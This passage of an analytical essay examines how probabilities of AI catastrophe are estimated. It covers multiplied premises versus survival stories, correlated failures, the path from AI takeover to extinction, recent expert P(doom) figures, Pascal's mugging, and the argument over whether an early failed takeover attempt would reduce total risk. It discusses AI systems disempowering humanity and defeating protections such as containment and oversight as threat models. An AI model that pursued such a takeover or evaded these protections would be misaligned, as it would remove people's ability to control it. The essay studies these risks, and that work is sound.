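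In a reply to their critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that the bound is far too high. They are happy to add Dung's scenario as a fifth story. They compare the problem to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. You might think of illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels as reasons the friend would stay away. There could be others, but it would be odd if the real reason were one you had never thought of.

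That comparison is too generous, because people have often seen friends miss parties but have never seen a civilisation deal with superhuman AI. Still, an omitted story has to be fairly likely to work to change the estimates much. If a fifth story had a 20% chance of working after the other four had failed, it would lower the moderate optimist's figure from 6.25% to 5% and the pessimist's from 65.6% to 52.5%.

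A more serious problem is that the published estimates refer to different events. Carlsmith's covers permanent disempowerment by 2070. Cappelen and colleagues consider thousands of years, and count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. If AIs held political control but left people free in their personal lives, Cappelen and colleagues would class that as survival, but it could be a takeover, and probably a catastrophe by Carlsmith's standards. So Carlsmith's 5% and the pessimist's 66% can't be treated as the bottom and top of one range. Dung's method requires choosing one event and one date, then doing both calculations for them.

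The word "bound" is also too strong. A lower bound allows for routes that people left out, but not for mistakes about the ones they included. If Carlsmith's premises were less likely than he thought, the true risk could be below his lower bound.

### When the steps are linked

Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one is estimated given what happened in the earlier steps. Both methods require this, but it is hard to do. Carlsmith warns that people may not adequately imagine how much they would change their minds about one premise if they learned that the previous ones were true.

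Suppose someone doesn't know whether making AI safe is easy or hard, and considers the two equally likely. If it is easy, each survival story has a 10% chance of failing, and if it is hard, each has a 90% chance. The average for any one story is 50%, so careless multiplication gives a P(doom) of 6%. But the stories tend to fail together, and the correct figure is

½ × 0.1⁴ + ½ × 0.9⁴ ≈ 33%.

The difference arises because one story's failure is evidence that the others will fail too. If the first story fails, the problem is probably hard, so the chance that the second also fails rises from 50% to 82%.

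The same thing happens with steps to disaster. If six steps are independent and each is 60% likely, the chance that all six happen is 4.7%. If each is instead 90% likely when people are careless and 30% likely when they are careful, and the two cases are equally likely, each step is still 60% likely overall, but the chance that all six happen is 27%.

Links like these are plausible. A race between companies makes a ban harder to agree on, leaves less time for alignment research and gives everyone a reason to cut back on oversight. These links also affect Dung's proposal. Ignoring them makes both results too low, so Dung's is still a valid lower bound, but the survival-story calculation is no longer an upper bound.

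One step can also make the next less likely. The case for welcoming an early failed attempt assumes this. If a trillion dollars of damage frightened people enough to cut the chance of permanent disempowerment from 40% to 20%, Carlsmith's result would fall by half. He expects some correction, such as product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and points out that nuclear accidents led some countries to use less nuclear power. But he thinks people would have less opportunity to learn from failures if AI abilities grew very quickly, or if the safer systems were too expensive to compete.

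### From a lost contest to extinction

AI systems could win a contest without killing everyone, so estimating the risk of extinction involves further steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, sets them out. First, a dangerous process involving AI has serious real-world effects, which spread widely. People fail to stop them, and civilisation suffers a catastrophe. Efforts to preserve or rebuild what is left then fail too. Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the whole sequence.

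Anyone who predicts extinction also has to explain why no group of people would survive or adapt. Predicting permanent disempowerment requires less explanation, because it could happen even if everyone survived.

The paper gives no probabilities, but it lists six kinds of protection that might fail: alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention and recovery. Several of these may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure. For example, an attack that disabled a country's communications would make it harder both to stop the AI and to rebuild afterwards. The number of protections therefore doesn't show that extinction is unlikely, though extinction by this route cannot be more likely than the takeover it starts from. Someone who gives takeover a 10% chance, and thinks a third of takeovers would kill everyone, should put this kind of extinction at about 3%.

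### What recent expert figures refer to

P(doom) figures in the news often come without a published calculation. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported a colleague who had resigned over the dangers of AI. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". GDN Online reports that he called the risk from existing models "low" but worried that AI might soon begin to improve itself. He therefore sees a wide margin today but still gives a high P(doom).

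Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC within days that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". He has given other figures in a 2024 radio interview, covered in Madhyamam's *AI could pose an existential threat*, and in a public conversation, covered in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. In the public conversation, he said that such numbers are "all just gut feelings".

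Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying on the first night that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and that people would be no more able to stop them than he could stop the US military. A week later, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he discussed the coming year on the Dwarkesh Podcast, speaking as a private citizen.

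| Speaker and occasion | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, BBC Radio 4, 2024 | Human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
| Hinton, public conversation | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years | 20% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 10% |
| Hinton, BBC, September 2026 | Human extinction | Not given | About 10% |
| Christiano, 9 November 2026 | AI takeover | 3 years | "High risk", and about 50% if development continues as fast as possible |
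| Christiano, 16 November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | Nearer 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers race without precautions |

According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, Hinton said at the November lectures that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. This warning cannot go in the table as a probability.

Several of these estimates are close to 10%, but they are for different outcomes. Hubinger and Hinton were talking about extinction, while Christiano was talking about a takeover that many people might survive, though he thought it "reasonably likely" that many would die.

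The estimates also cover different periods. If Hubinger's risk were exactly 10% and spread evenly over the decade, it would be about 1% a year, a tenth of what Christiano suggests for the next year alone. This comparison is rough because neither expects the risk to be spread evenly. Hubinger is worried about systems that don't exist yet, and Christiano places much of the three-year risk after the first year.

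Christiano's figures also depend on what people do. His 50% estimate is conditional on development continuing at full speed, though he thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even if governments slowed it down. Quoting the 50% without that condition misrepresents a warning about one policy as an unconditional forecast.

It isn't always clear how literally to take the numbers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that a 10% P(doom) can be shorthand inside an AI company for enormous uncertainty, and that "doom" covers several kinds of disaster, including people using AI as a weapon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could describe almost any of these disasters.

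The people whose estimates reach the news may not represent researchers in general. When The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, three said no, though five people are too few for a survey. Carlsmith raises the same concern about himself, since most of the people he discusses AI risk with were already worried about it.

These differences matter for the debate about early attempts because a warning is worth more when the later risk is high. If a warning would halve that risk and people act on half of all failed attempts, the two-stage model's limit on an attempt's chance of success is about 2.7% when the later risk is 10%, and 20% when it is 50%. But a very pessimistic estimate for the next few years may also imply that AI systems will soon have a real chance of winning, in which case fewer attempts would fall below the limit.

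### Whether a slim chance of disaster is enough

One response to such uncertain estimates is that the exact figure hardly matters, because even a slim chance of disaster would justify action. The chance here is humanity's chance of disaster, not an AI's chance of winning a particular fight. Even the strong optimist's estimate of one in 10,000 amounts to 800,000 expected deaths if the disaster would kill all eight billion people alive.

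Critics call this a "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. You are almost sure he is lying, but however small a chance you give him of telling the truth, he can promise a reward large enough to make up for it. Someone who simply multiplies values by probabilities therefore has to hand over the wallet. Since that seems absurd, the critics conclude that people shouldn't let huge stakes and tiny probabilities decide what they do about AI either.

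Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, agrees that something may be wrong with acting on a probability such as 10⁻²⁰. But he argues that society routinely acts on risks of around one in a million, and that most people think this prudent. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and a failure leads to a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airlines still train pilots for engine failure, and pilots plan for it before every flight. Astronomers search for asteroids on a collision course with Earth, although the chance of a "planet killer" hitting it is roughly one in a million to one in ten million per century.

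Ignoring small risks also gives different answers depending on how the risks are divided up. Lewis estimates that crossing a British road once without looking carries about an 8-in-a-million risk of injury. Someone who ignored this risk each time and crossed one road a day without looking for 70 years would have almost a one-in-five chance of being injured.

The precautionary principle has a similar difficulty. On one version, decision-makers should not choose policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh points out that no single year of AI development would obviously break this rule if the risk built up slowly. Cappelen and colleagues reply that each year of development makes AI harder to give up, so the decision to continue for another year should account for the later risks it makes more likely.

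Whether the mugging charge applies to work on AI risk depends on the chance that the work changes the outcome. Defenders often answer the charge by saying that P(doom) is high, but this doesn't show that the work would help. Suppose a hurricane has a 50% chance of hitting a town, and a stranger offers to turn it away with a spell for $100. Buying the spell would be foolish, even though the danger is large and real. But a sound sea wall could be a good investment against a flood with only a 1% chance of happening.

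The same test applies to AI. If 1,000 people built a system for halting AI development quickly, and it lowered the risk of takeover by one percentage point, each person would have lowered the risk by an average of 1 in 100,000. That is ten times Lewis's one in a million. Whether their work was worthwhile would then be an ordinary cost-benefit question, as Lewis says it should be for risks of this size.

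Actions can also make a disaster more likely. If a project had a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing a takeover and a one-in-12,000 chance of causing one, it would reduce the chance of a takeover by only one in 60,000. A slight error in either estimate could mean that the project does more harm than good. Delaying AI might carry a similar risk, since Cappelen and colleagues accept that advanced AI may reduce the chance of something else destroying humanity.

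Uncertainty about whether an early takeover attempt would raise or lower the total risk is a bigger problem for the idea of welcoming such attempts than small probabilities are. In the original two-stage example, an attempt with a 1% chance of success lowered the total risk by about nine percentage points if people responded to half of all failed attempts. That reduction is too large to dismiss as a Pascal's mugging. But if people never responded, the attempt would only add risk.
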